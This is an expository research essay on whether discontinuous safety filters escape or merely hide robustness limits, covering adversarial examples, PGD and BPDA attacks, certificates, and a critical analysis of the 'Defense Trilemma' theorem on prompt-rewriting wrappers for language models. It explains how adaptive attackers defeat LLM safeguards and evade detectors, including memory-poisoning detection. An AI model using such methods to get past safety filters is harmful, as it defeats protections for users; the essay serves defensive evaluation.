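# Do discontinuous safety components escape robustness limits or only hide them?

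## Adversarial examples, adaptive attackers and what counts as discontinuous

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that a network labeled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and got the label "ostrich" for every altered picture they printed. Such changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

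Researchers have since proposed many defenses, meaning changes to a model, or extra components around it, that should stop such inputs from working. Some defenses treat similar inputs similarly throughout, while others contain a jump, such as a filter that blocks everything scoring above 0.8 or a step that rounds each pixel before it reaches the model. Some proofs about what defenses cannot do assume that the defense has no jumps. One of these is in *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) and concerns filters that rewrite prompts to language models. Such proofs don't apply to a component with a jump, but an attacker may still be able to defeat it. Researchers can easily misjudge whether an attacker can, because jumps often disable the tool they use to look for failures.

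### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error at all, or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program classified as harmless.

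An attacker's capability usually means a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make to an input. Change is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel or as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the first measure with ε = 0.031, or 8/256 of the brightness range, for most of the defenses they tested. The budget only roughly matches what people notice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is imperceptible but can produce a huge Euclidean distance.

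An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute anything from them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the final answer. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule that security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to work out why standard attacks fail on the defense and to design one that succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 defenses for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

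### Searching with gradients

Random guessing is a poor way to find adversarial examples, as the digits experiment suggests. The usual search follows a gradient, which is the list of slopes showing how fast some number rises as each input value rises a little. The number here is the loss, which is large when the model's answer is wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the strongest attack of this kind, and it became the standard one. It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss there. It then moves every input value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back to the edge any value that has left the budget, and repeats. In symbols, with L for the loss and y for the true label,

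x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t), y) ),

where Proj is the pulling back.

Suppose an "image" has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier computes the score s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.25 and answers "stop sign" when s is above zero. A real stop sign at (0.50, 0.50) scores 0.25. With ε = 0.10, each pixel may end up anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. The step α is 0.04. The attacker wants to lower s, so −s can serve as the loss. The slopes of −s are −1 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, so the attacker should lower both pixels.

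| Step | Pixels after the move | Pixels after pulling back | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | (0.52, 0.47) | 0.21 |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.43) | (0.48, 0.43) | 0.09 |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.39) | (0.44, 0.40) | −0.01 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.36) | (0.40, 0.40) | −0.05 |

After two steps, the answer is no longer "stop sign". Only 1/64 of the permitted square has a score below zero, so random guessing would take about 64 tries on average, even with only two pixels.

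In a real network the slopes differ from place to place, so PGD recomputes them at each step. The earlier fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes them once and takes a single step, which makes it weaker. A search can also get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that no one can be certain an attack has found the worst example.

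Gradient-based attacks need a slope to follow. An attacker with black-box access who receives scores can estimate the slopes by changing one input value at a time, but this is slow. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for a single gradient on a 200 × 200 color image.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A function is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes when its input changes little enough. It is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number k such that moving the input by any distance ε moves the output by at most kε. The smallest such k is the function's Lipschitz constant, which *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes as, in effect, a bound on the function's slope. A function is differentiable where it has a well-defined slope. The table uses functions of one variable to show how these properties differ.

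| Function | Continuous? | Lipschitz? | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x, for x from 0 to 1 | Yes | No, it is infinitely steep at 0 | Exists for every x above 0 |
| 1000x | Yes | Yes, constant 1000 | 1000 everywhere |
| ReLU: x if x is positive, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes, constant 1 | 1 or 0, none at the kink |
| Rounding to the nearest whole number | No, it jumps at 0.5, 1.5 and so on | No | 0, none at the jumps |

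Continuity alone guarantees almost no robustness. The function f(x) = 1000x is continuous, yet changing its input by 0.001 changes its output by 1. Szegedy and colleagues called the mappings that networks learn "fairly discontinuous", but their own method assumed a continuous loss, so they were using the term loosely to describe mappings they had found to be steep.

ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks, is not differentiable at its kink, but the kink is a single point and PGD hardly ever lands on it. Attention, the central operation in today's language models, is continuous, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is not Lipschitz, because its slope has no upper limit. A theorem that needs only continuity can therefore cover an attention layer, but one that needs a Lipschitz constant cannot.

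Being discontinuous and lacking useful gradients are different properties. Rounding has both, since it jumps and is flat between the jumps. A function that equals x below zero and x + 1 from zero upward also jumps, but an attacker can follow its slope of 1 on either side. Even without jumps, a curve can be so flat over long stretches that a computer records its slope as zero. Researchers call a lack of useful gradients "gradient masking" when inputs that fool the model still exist.

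### Every classifier jumps somewhere

If a rule answers yes or no on a connected space of inputs, meaning one that is all in one piece, and it ever gives both answers, it must jump somewhere. Suppose a path joins a "yes" input to a "no" input. Whatever the answer at the midpoint, one half of the path still has "yes" at one end and "no" at the other, and that half can be split in the same way. After twenty rounds the two ends are about a million times closer together and still get opposite answers. The halving can continue indefinitely, so at the point where the ends meet, an arbitrarily small change flips the output. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) proves the general statement for inputs confined to a box: a classifier is continuous if and only if it always gives the same answer.

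The argument also gives attackers a method, since halving the path requires only the final answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defenses with attacks that use only those answers, such as one that moves along the boundary between two labels, searching for the point closest to the original input. These attacks need many more queries than PGD, but they don't need a gradient.

Each pixel in a stored image takes one of 256 levels, so the possible images form a set of isolated points. Every function on such a set is continuous, so continuity can't distinguish one function from another. Distances between the points are still meaningful, and they determine whether an attack succeeds.

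A jump therefore cannot distinguish a defended classifier from an undefended one, because both have jumps. In the usual design, a network computes a continuous score for each label and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. The scores can be Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues note that the classifier never is, unless it assigns every input the same label. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) gives the simplest example, a network that divides the input space in two along a flat surface. The network has no Lipschitz constant near that surface, but away from it small input changes don't affect its output.

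Robustness depends on how far the inputs lie from the jump, a distance called the margin. For a classifier, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, a definition that works equally well for networks with rounded internal values. In the two-pixel example, lowering both pixels by d lowers the score by 3d, so the answer changes once d reaches 0.25/3, or about 0.083. An attacker with ε = 0.10 can therefore change the answer, but no attack within ε = 0.05 can.

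A large lead in the score does not guarantee a large margin. Von Berg and colleagues observe that one can rescale all the scores without changing any prediction. Brau and colleagues plotted the scores of a standard image network, a ResNet-56, around one photograph. The correct label led by 10.2 at the photograph itself, but the lead was gone at a distance of about 0.07. For a second network, which they chose for its small Lipschitz constant, they could prove that the label stayed the same up to a distance of about 0.24.

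### The worst case and the attacks that were tried

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a permitted change can alter the answer is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as networks grow, at least in the worst case.

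Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy from above and below. For the estimate from above, they attack the model and report its remaining accuracy, called attacked accuracy. This is always at least as high as robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might have found more failures. Brau and colleagues report that the best result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is an attacked accuracy of 74%. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

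They use certificates for the lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the output for a given input. If the scores have a known Lipschitz constant, the proof takes one division. For a yes/no classifier with a single score s and Lipschitz constant L, the answer at x cannot change within a distance of |s(x)|/L. The two-pixel score has L = 3 when ε limits each pixel separately, so the certificate reaches 0.25/3, which here is exactly the margin. For deep networks it normally falls short of the margin, often far short, because the available estimates of L are too high. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model that is wrong at x stays wrong within the certified distance. The software that issues certificates can have bugs too. Brau and colleagues report that a flawed program certified 98.42% of a test set of digits at a budget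 within which adversarial examples existed for more than 98.42% of the set.

Under these definitions, a defense makes a model more robust at a given ε if it raises robust accuracy. The model only appears more robust if attacked accuracy rises because the attacks got weaker, while robust accuracy stays the same or falls.

Rounding can remove adversarial examples or only hide them from some attacks, even with two pixels. Suppose the defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing s, and the attacker has ε = 0.06. Without rounding, the stop sign at (0.50, 0.50) was safe because its margin was 0.083. Rounding shrinks the margin to 0.05 and creates an adversarial example, since (0.44, 0.44) becomes (0.4, 0.4) and scores −0.05. PGD will almost never find it, because the slope is zero, so the search stays where it started, and only one random start in 144 lands in the right corner.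 An attacker can find it easily by following the slope of the unrounded score instead, which is the idea behind Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the constant 1.25 in the score is changed to 1.38 and the attacker has ε = 0.045, the same rounding increases the margin from 0.04 to 0.05. PGD and every other attack then fail, because no adversarial example is within ε of the stop sign.

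## The theorem that a continuous defense cannot be complete

*The Defense Trilemma*, which Bhatt and colleagues released in April 2026, is about wrappers, which are defenses that rewrite an input before the model sees it. A wrapper is a function D that takes a prompt x and returns another prompt, D(x). A second function, f, gives every prompt an unsafe score, a number for how badly the model behaves on it. Prompts that score under a limit τ are safe, and prompts that score over it are unsafe. *Formal Framework*, a page on the project's website, defines the properties that a designer would want D to have:

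- Continuous: nearly identical prompts get nearly identical rewrites.
- Utility-preserving: D(x) = x for every safe prompt, so ordinary users notice nothing.
- Complete: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so whatever reaches the model is safe.

No wrapper can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at once if the space of prompts is connected, f is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist. A wrapper can have any two of the three properties. Replacing every prompt with the same harmless one is continuous and complete, but it makes the system useless. Changing nothing is continuous and utility-preserving, but it stops no attack. A filter with a jump can be utility-preserving and complete. Bhatt and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the result is not in doubt, but how much it implies about real defenses is less clear.

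### The proof

The proof needs one more technical condition, that the space is "Hausdorff", which every space with ordinary distances meets.

1. The points that D leaves unchanged form a closed set, which means that the set includes every point its members close in on. Suppose that unchanged points x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on close in on a point z. Because D is continuous, D(x₁), D(x₂), D(x₃) and so on close in on D(z). But these are the same points as before, so they also close in on z. Hence D(z) = z.
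2. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By step 1, it also leaves unchanged every point that safe prompts close in on.
3. The safe region is open: because f is continuous, a prompt that scores strictly under τ has only safe prompts in its immediate surroundings. In a connected space, the only sets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. The safe region is neither, so it is not closed, and there must be a point z outside it that safe prompts close in on.
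4. Scores under τ can only close in on a score of τ or less, so f(z) is at most τ. Since z is not safe, f(z) is also at least τ. Hence f(z) = τ.
5. By step 2, D(z) = z. The score after the defense is still exactly τ, which is not strictly under τ, so D is not complete.

The proof uses the continuity of D only in step 1. A discontinuous wrapper can leave all the safe prompts near z unchanged and still rewrite z.

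### How much a jump escapes

Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let τ = 0.5. The table compares four wrappers for this case. The third is Bhatt and colleagues' counterexample showing that their theorem needs continuity.

| Wrapper | Continuous? | Utility-preserving? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | No, everything from 0.5 upward ends at exactly 0.5 |
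| x up to 0.5, then 1 − x | Yes | Yes | No, but only the prompt 0.5 fails |
| x below 0.5, then 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| min(x, 0.49) | Yes | No, it lowers prompts between 0.49 and 0.5 by up to 0.01 | Yes |

The first wrapper fails only because the definition of "complete" requires scores strictly below τ, which is 0.5 here. It would pass if scores equal to τ were allowed. The second wrapper folds the unsafe half of the line back onto the safe half, which brings every unsafe prompt strictly below τ. Only the prompt 0.5 remains at the limit, so the discontinuous rule does better than the second wrapper on that prompt alone.

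Even that gain is small, because a jump only prevents the score from reaching τ exactly. The discontinuous rule turns 0.5 into 0, but it has to let 0.4999 through, because 0.4999 counts as safe and the rule is utility-preserving. If a score of 0.5 means dangerous behavior, a score of 0.4999 does too. The same is true in every connected space. Steps 3 and 4 of the proof don't depend on D, so there are always safe prompts with scores arbitrarily close to τ, and every utility-preserving wrapper passes them on, whether or not it has jumps.

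A designer can therefore make the theorem harmless without using a jump. *The Engineering Prescription*, another page on the project's website, recommends setting τ at a level where the model's behavior is still benign, such as a polite refusal. A lower τ leaves fewer prompts with a guarantee against rewriting, but in the example, the wrapper min(x, 0.49) removes that guarantee for only 1% of the prompts.

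Continuity can do much more harm when the safe region is in two pieces. Keep the same line of prompts and the same τ, but let f(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|, which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Prompts below 0.25 and above 0.75 are now safe. A continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must still output 0.25 at 0.25 and 0.75 at 0.75, so for at least one prompt in between it must output 0.5, the most dangerous prompt. Lowering τ doesn't prevent this, and neither does allowing scores equal to τ. A discontinuous wrapper can avoid it by sending the left half of the unsafe stretch to 0 and the right half to 1.

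A discontinuous defense can escape a serious limit or a trivial one, depending on the shape of the safe region. The trilemma does not distinguish these cases, because its proof uses nothing about the region's shape except that the region is neither empty nor the whole space.

### Two versions with Lipschitz constants

A failure at a single point with a score of exactly τ would hardly worry anyone, so Bhatt and colleagues add two stronger results. Both need distances between prompts and limits on steepness. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, K the Lipschitz constant of D, and z the point that the theorem says D must leave unchanged. Their first addition is the bound

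f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·dist(x, z).

Because D leaves z unchanged, D(x) lies within K·dist(x, z) of z. The score is τ at z and can fall by at most L times the distance from z, so D(x) scores at least τ − LK·dist(x, z). For example, if L = 2 and K = 1, a prompt at a distance of 0.01 from z still scores at least τ − 0.02 after the defense is applied.

This bound limits how far below τ the defense can push prompts near z, but it doesn't prevent the defense from making them safe. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, also on the website, acknowledges that the bound "limits depth, not direction". The folding wrapper has L = K = 1 and meets the bound exactly, since it turns 0.6 into 0.4, which is safe.

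The second addition guarantees real failures, but its condition is harder to meet. It uses another constant, ℓ, the most that f changes per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite. Unlike L, which covers every direction, ℓ covers only the directions in which the defense moves prompts. *T3 · Persistent Unsafe Region* describes the argument as a budget for how much the defense can lower the score. Since D(x) is within K·dist(x, z) of z, it is within (K + 1)·dist(x, z) of x. The defense can therefore lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z), and any prompt whose score exceeds τ by more than this stays unsafe. If G, the slope of f at z in its steepest direction, is greater than ℓ(K + 1), such prompts exist near z and fill a region of positive size.

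If G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1, the score is about τ + 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 from z in the steepest direction. The defense can move that prompt by at most 0.2 and lower its score by at most 0.2, so the prompt stays about 0.3 over the limit.

The condition is hard to meet. A utility-preserving wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so it preserves the distance between any two of them, and K is at least 1. The score must therefore rise at z more than twice as steeply as it changes along any path the defense uses. This can happen only if the defense moves prompts in directions that do little to lower the score. If f is equally steep in all directions, then ℓ = L, and the condition always fails because G is at most L. It also fails for every wrapper in the example where f(x) = x, because any move changes the score by exactly the distance moved. G and ℓ are therefore both 1, and 1 is never greater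 than K + 1.

A defense doesn't need a jump to escape this version either. Once K reaches G/ℓ − 1, the theorem no longer rules out success, so a continuous wrapper that changes its rewrites steeply enough escapes it just as a hard threshold does. A larger K also widens the band covered by the first bound, but this only means that the bound permits lower scores. That is not much of a drawback for the defender, although Bhatt and colleagues call the choice of K a dilemma because of it.

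### The version for finite sets

Real systems accept a finite number of prompts, so every wrapper on them is continuous, just as every function on stored images is. For this case, Bhatt and colleagues prove a different result that doesn't use topology. If a utility-preserving wrapper on a finite set never sends two different prompts to the same output, it leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe, so a complete wrapper must merge at least two prompts.

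Suppose the wrapper turns an unsafe prompt, u, into a safe prompt, s. Because s is safe, the wrapper leaves it unchanged, so two different prompts, u and s, both come out as s.

The finite version of the theorem allows a complete defense. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone and replaces every unsafe one with "Hello" is utility-preserving and complete, and on a finite set it also counts as continuous. It gives up only reversibility, since nobody can tell from the "Hello" that reaches the model what the user typed. Most designers would see that as the purpose of a filter. Bhatt and colleagues similarly describe this merging of prompts as how a defense works, not as a failure. They conclude that any logging or attack detection has to happen before the wrapper acts, because the evidence is gone afterward.

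Rounding also merges inputs, but it changes safe inputs that don't lie on its grid. It is therefore usually not utility-preserving in this strict sense, so the trilemma would not apply to it even if it were continuous.

A second finite result is a discrete counterpart of the point with score τ. If a chain of small edits leads from a safe prompt to one that scores at least τ, some single edit raises the score from below τ to τ or more. This shows where a filter's boundary has to be, but not that the filter's boundary will be in the wrong place.

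### Randomized defenses

A wrapper might also choose its rewrite of a prompt x at random. Let g(x) be the average unsafe score of its rewrites. Bhatt and colleagues prove that if g is continuous and equals f on every safe prompt, there is again a point z where f(z) = τ and g(z) = τ. The difference g − f is continuous and is zero on the safe prompts, so it must also be zero at any point that safe prompts get arbitrarily close to, including z. At z, the rewrites either all score exactly τ or sometimes score above it. For example, if τ is 0.5 and half of the rewrites score 0.4, the other half must average 0.6.

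The theorem assumes that g is continuous, and Bhatt and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a defense whose rejection probability jumps. But such a defense can still be weak. Suppose that, on the line where f(x) = x, the wrapper has a 90% chance of replacing any prompt of 0.5 or more with 0. The average score then jumps at 0.5, from almost 0.5 down to 0.05, so the theorem doesn't apply. Every prompt's average score is below 0.5, and the worst prompt, x = 1, averages only 0.1. Yet an attacker who sends x = 1 has a 10% chance of getting it through unaltered on each try, and about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

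The theorem also covers conversations, since it applies separately to each turn where the wrapper and the scores meet its conditions. It applies to a chain of tools behind the wrapper only if the whole chain leaves safe prompts unchanged. Few useful tools do that, because a tool normally transforms its input.

### Prompts are strings

The main theorem needs a connected space, but prompts are strings of tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a paper on proving that a model will not leak protected information, treats prompts as a finite set of strings up to some maximum length, which is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues show that the theorem fails without connectedness, using a space of two separate points, one safe and one unsafe. In that space, a defense that sends the unsafe point to the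 safe one is continuous, utility-preserving and complete.

Their answer relies on the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result that a continuous function on a closed part of a suitable space can be extended to the whole space. If the scored prompts are points in a connected space of this kind, some continuous f on the whole space agrees with all the observed scores, and the trilemma applies to f. *From Discrete to Continuous*, another page on the website, gives the example of four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, with τ = 0.50, and concludes that one safe and one unsafe prompt in a benchmark are enough for the impossibility to hold.

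But none of these four prompts scores exactly 0.50, so the failure that the theorem guarantees is at none of them. Suppose the prompts are evenly spaced on a line and straight lines connect their scores. The score then reaches 0.50 about 43% of the way from the second prompt to the third, where there is no prompt. A continuous wrapper can leave everything up to that point unchanged and move later points steadily back along the line, so that the third and fourth prompts both map to the first. It handles all four prompts correctly, and its only failure is at a point that no user can type. Every other way of connecting the scores also has such a point, as the page correctly says, but none of these points has to be a real prompt.

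*Formal Framework* also argues that production systems are "effectively continuous". Its examples are a tokenizer that varies continuously as someone edits the text, a classifier with a continuous score, and a rewriting step that works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents tokens. The tokenizer is a poor example because its output is a sequence of whole tokens, and a continuous function from a connected space to a set of separate points must be constant. The classifier's score may be continuous, but its decision switches abruptly between passing and blocking a prompt.

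Embeddings are the best case for the argument, because they do lie in a continuous space. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that the language models studied give different prompts different continuous representations. Real prompts are thus separate points in a continuous space, with gaps between them. The theorem's assumptions are reasonable for an attacker who can feed arbitrary vectors into the model and so use the gaps, but an attacker who types text can reach only the points that correspond to real prompts. *MEMSAD* (2026), which is about detecting poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, shows that within a region where the network behaves linearly, finding the smallest change to an embedding that evades the detector takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best evasion made of real tokens is NP-hard. The hardness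 result is only partly reassuring, because it concerns finding the best solution in the worst case, and an attacker needs only one that works.

On strings, then, a complete and utility-preserving wrapper always exists if there is at least one safe prompt to send the unsafe ones to. But it is hard to compute, because it has to recognize every unsafe prompt and the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* attributes the difficulty to the need to cover every prompt when certifying a model, since running the model on one given prompt is quick. This obstacle doesn't depend on continuity, so making the wrapper discontinuous doesn't remove it.

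### The experiments

Bhatt and colleagues also compare their theory with measurements on three language models. The measurements give each model's unsafe score on a grid whose axes are how indirectly a prompt asks for something unsafe and how much it appeals to authority. The average score was 0.93 for Llama-3-8B and 0.73 for GPT-OSS-20B, while GPT-5-Mini's scores peaked at 0.50. The paper describes nine predictions as consistent with the data, although its table marks one of them, about chains of tools, as not directly tested.

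Most of the other eight predictions describe the unsafe region or the attacks on it. One is that unsafe prompts fill extended areas of the grid, and another is that models with similar score surfaces share weak spots. Neither involves a wrapper, so confirming them provides little evidence that wrappers must fail. The prediction most directly relevant to the trilemma is that Llama-3-8B's high scores persist under a defense.

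Bhatt and colleagues' estimate for this prediction has a problem. They put G at about 5 at the steepest place where the score crosses τ. With ℓ ≈ 1 and K = 1, ℓ(K + 1) is about 2, so G exceeds it and the condition for a persistent unsafe region holds. These numbers assume a hypothetical defense that moves each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. On a smooth surface, the shortest path to the boundary runs in the direction in which the score falls fastest, so ℓ at that crossing should also be about 5. That makes ℓ(K + 1) about 10, and the condition fails.

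For GPT-5-Mini, the paper sets the limit τ at 0.50, so that no prompt scores above it, and counts the absence of a predicted failure as a success for the theory. But if the peak score is exactly 0.50, the proof still applies, because it requires only some point that is not safe. The theorem would then guarantee a "failure" in a model that the paper presents as having none.

### What the theorem leaves out, and how others have read it

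*Limitations & Counter-examples* gives a long list of approaches that the theorem does not cover:

- training the model itself to behave safely, or changing its architecture
- discontinuous defenses, such as hard blocklists and keyword filters
- filters on the model's output
- combinations of several defenses, and review by people
- limits τ that vary with the prompt
- systems that can refuse or redirect a prompt instead of passing on a rewritten one

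The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary filter that refuses everything above a fixed score, both because the filter has a jump and because it doesn't return a prompt. According to the page, though, using a defense that isn't a continuous wrapper doesn't remove the practical constraints identified in the paper. One of these is that defending can take far more work than attacking. A defender who divides each of d dimensions of prompt behavior into 25 bins has 625 cells to check when d = 2 and about 10¹⁴ when d = 10. An attacker who raises a score between 0 and 1 by at least 0.01 at every step needs at most 100 steps, whatever d is. This comparison doesn't assume a continuous defense, but it does assume that the defender checks cell by cell, and the page includes the caveat that a defense that learns to generalize may avoid that work. It also assumes that the attacker can always find a step that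 raises the score enough, which masked gradients make difficult.

Claims about the theorem have sometimes gone beyond what it proves. The code repository still uses an earlier title, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, and lists 39 files of Lean proofs where the website now lists 46. Its summary extends the result to "discrete token spaces" and to any mechanism that keeps the set of unchanged prompts from being exactly the safe region. This last condition nearly assumes the conclusion. A utility-preserving and complete wrapper leaves exactly the safe prompts unchanged, so a mechanism that prevents this rules out such a wrapper by definition.

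Some accounts of the theorem overstate or misstate it. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a practitioner's post from June, opens by presenting the theorem as one of two formal proofs that prompt injection, planting hostile instructions in text that an AI agent reads, "cannot be fully solved". It then correctly states the theorem as a much narrower result about continuous, utility-preserving wrappers. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) builds on the condition G > ℓ(K + 1) but swaps two of its letters, taking K as a bound for the model and G as one for the defense. The swapped condition would describe steep defenses, but the theorem applies to gentle ones.

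## The case that a discontinuity removes the limit

The simplest argument for discontinuous defenses is that a theorem does not apply when one of its assumptions fails, and a hard threshold violates the assumption of continuity. Bhatt and colleagues accept this, writing in *Limitations & Counter-examples* that hard blocklists, keyword filters and discrete classifiers "can be complete".

A discontinuous wrapper can replace every unsafe prompt with the same safe one, but it has to determine whether f(x) is under τ for every prompt. Sometimes that is easy, as with a rule that an AI agent may never call a payment tool. When f measures how badly a model behaves, checking this is most of the problem. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that giving up continuity doesn't remove practical burdens such as covering the space of prompts and monitoring those near the limit.

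### Moving prompts with a full table of scores

Bhatt and colleagues also tried discontinuous defenses on measured scores. They sent prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, had GPT-4.1 judge the answers, and entered the scores in a 25 × 25 grid with the same two axes as their other measurements. About 5,200 model calls, costing $15, filled 82 of the 625 cells. With τ = 0.5, 66 of the 82 were unsafe. A "bounded step" defense then moved cells toward safer ones by at most a fixed number of grid steps.

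| Largest permitted step | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|
| No defense | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |

The defense is complete on the grid with eight steps. This is consistent with the theorem about persistent unsafe regions, because the theorem's condition fails for every bounded-step defense in the sweep.

But the defense works from a finished table of scores. Bhatt and colleagues describe the eight-step version as essentially a projection onto the nearest safe cell, which requires knowing which cells are safe. A real filter receives prompts that no one has scored, and even in this study 543 cells had no score. The sweep also only looked up the score of each destination cell, without testing whether a program could rewrite a prompt to fit that cell and still keep what the user wanted.

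The sweep also doesn't show that the discontinuities caused the improvement. All the bounded-step defenses are discontinuous by the paper's account, and a longer reach improved the results. By the same extension theorem that Bhatt and colleagues apply to scores, some continuous function agrees with the eight-step defense on all 82 cells, so it would do equally well on them. They tested one smooth defense, which left 68 cells unsafe, but they built it to move cells almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls. This design makes it useful for testing their theorem but a poor comparison for the bounded-step defenses.

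### What a jump might do for a classifier

A defense can escape a theorem and still fail, so designers need another reason to expect a jump to help. Those who built jumps into image classifiers argued for three benefits, often more than one in the same work.

A jump might leave fewer adversarial examples within the budget, which would be real robustness. Or it might leave just as many but make them harder to find, a benefit that disappears once someone finds a better way to search.

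A discontinuous component might also remove the attacker's change to the input. Call the component g and the model that receives its output h. If g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ within ε of x, then h receives the same input whichever x′ the attacker chooses, and knowing the defense doesn't help. Rounding achieved this in the two-pixel example with the constant 1.38. If g removes only part of the change, robustness depends on whether h still labels the result correctly.

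### k-winners-take-all

The stated aim of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, was to make adversarial examples hard to find. Earlier work had suggested that accurate classifiers always have such examples, so they sought a network whose examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept, γ, was 0.1 or 0.2 in their main tests.

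Suppose a layer's outputs are 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k = 2, so the layer keeps the first two. A tiny change to the image can lift the third output above the second, and the layer then keeps the third instead. If a unit in the next layer multiplies the second output by 0.7 and the third by −0.4, the contribution of these two outputs to its input drops from about 1.4 to about −0.8. In general the jump is (Wⱼ − Wᵢ)x\*, where x\* is the two outputs' shared value when they swap, and Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights on the dropped output and its replacement. A smaller γ raises the cutoff x\*, which makes the jumps larger.

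Between swaps the network is linear, and its gradient is correct but describes only the current piece. Xiao and colleagues wanted the pieces to be so small that an attacker's steps nearly always leave them. They proved a theorem about this for one layer with m inputs and l outputs before training, when the weights are random and the biases are zero. Brightening or darkening a whole image then leaves the winners unchanged, so only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the image counts. Take any image x. If

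l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for a large enough constant C, then almost certainly every image whose perpendicular change is at least √β times the length of x has a different set of winners. The proof has three steps:

1. For one changed image x′, look at the outputs that were just above or just below the cutoff. Moving to x′ gives each of them an independent random push. Some output from above will almost certainly fall past one from below, and the chance that none does shrinks exponentially with γl.
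2. This has to hold for all x′ at a given angle from x at once. A finite set of test points can stand in for them, but its size grows exponentially with m, so the layer must be wide enough to outweigh it.
3. The images that share one set of winners form a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. If every image at the given angle has different winners from x, so does every image at a larger angle.

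The theorem requires a very wide layer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With ε = 0.031 and typical pixel values around 0.5, an attacker can change an image by about 6% of its length, so β is about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the layer would need more than 100 million outputs even if C were 1, and the widest layers of the ResNet-18 that Xiao and colleagues tested have 65,536. Jumps may well be dense in narrower layers too, and Xiao and colleagues' plots of the loss around test images are jagged, but the theorem doesn't prove it for those networks.

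Dense jumps are also no evidence that fewer failures exist. The theorem covers which outputs win, not whether the label stays right. If anything, it guarantees that every image lies close to a point where the layer's output changes abruptly. The argument for the defense therefore depends on the attacker's search failing.

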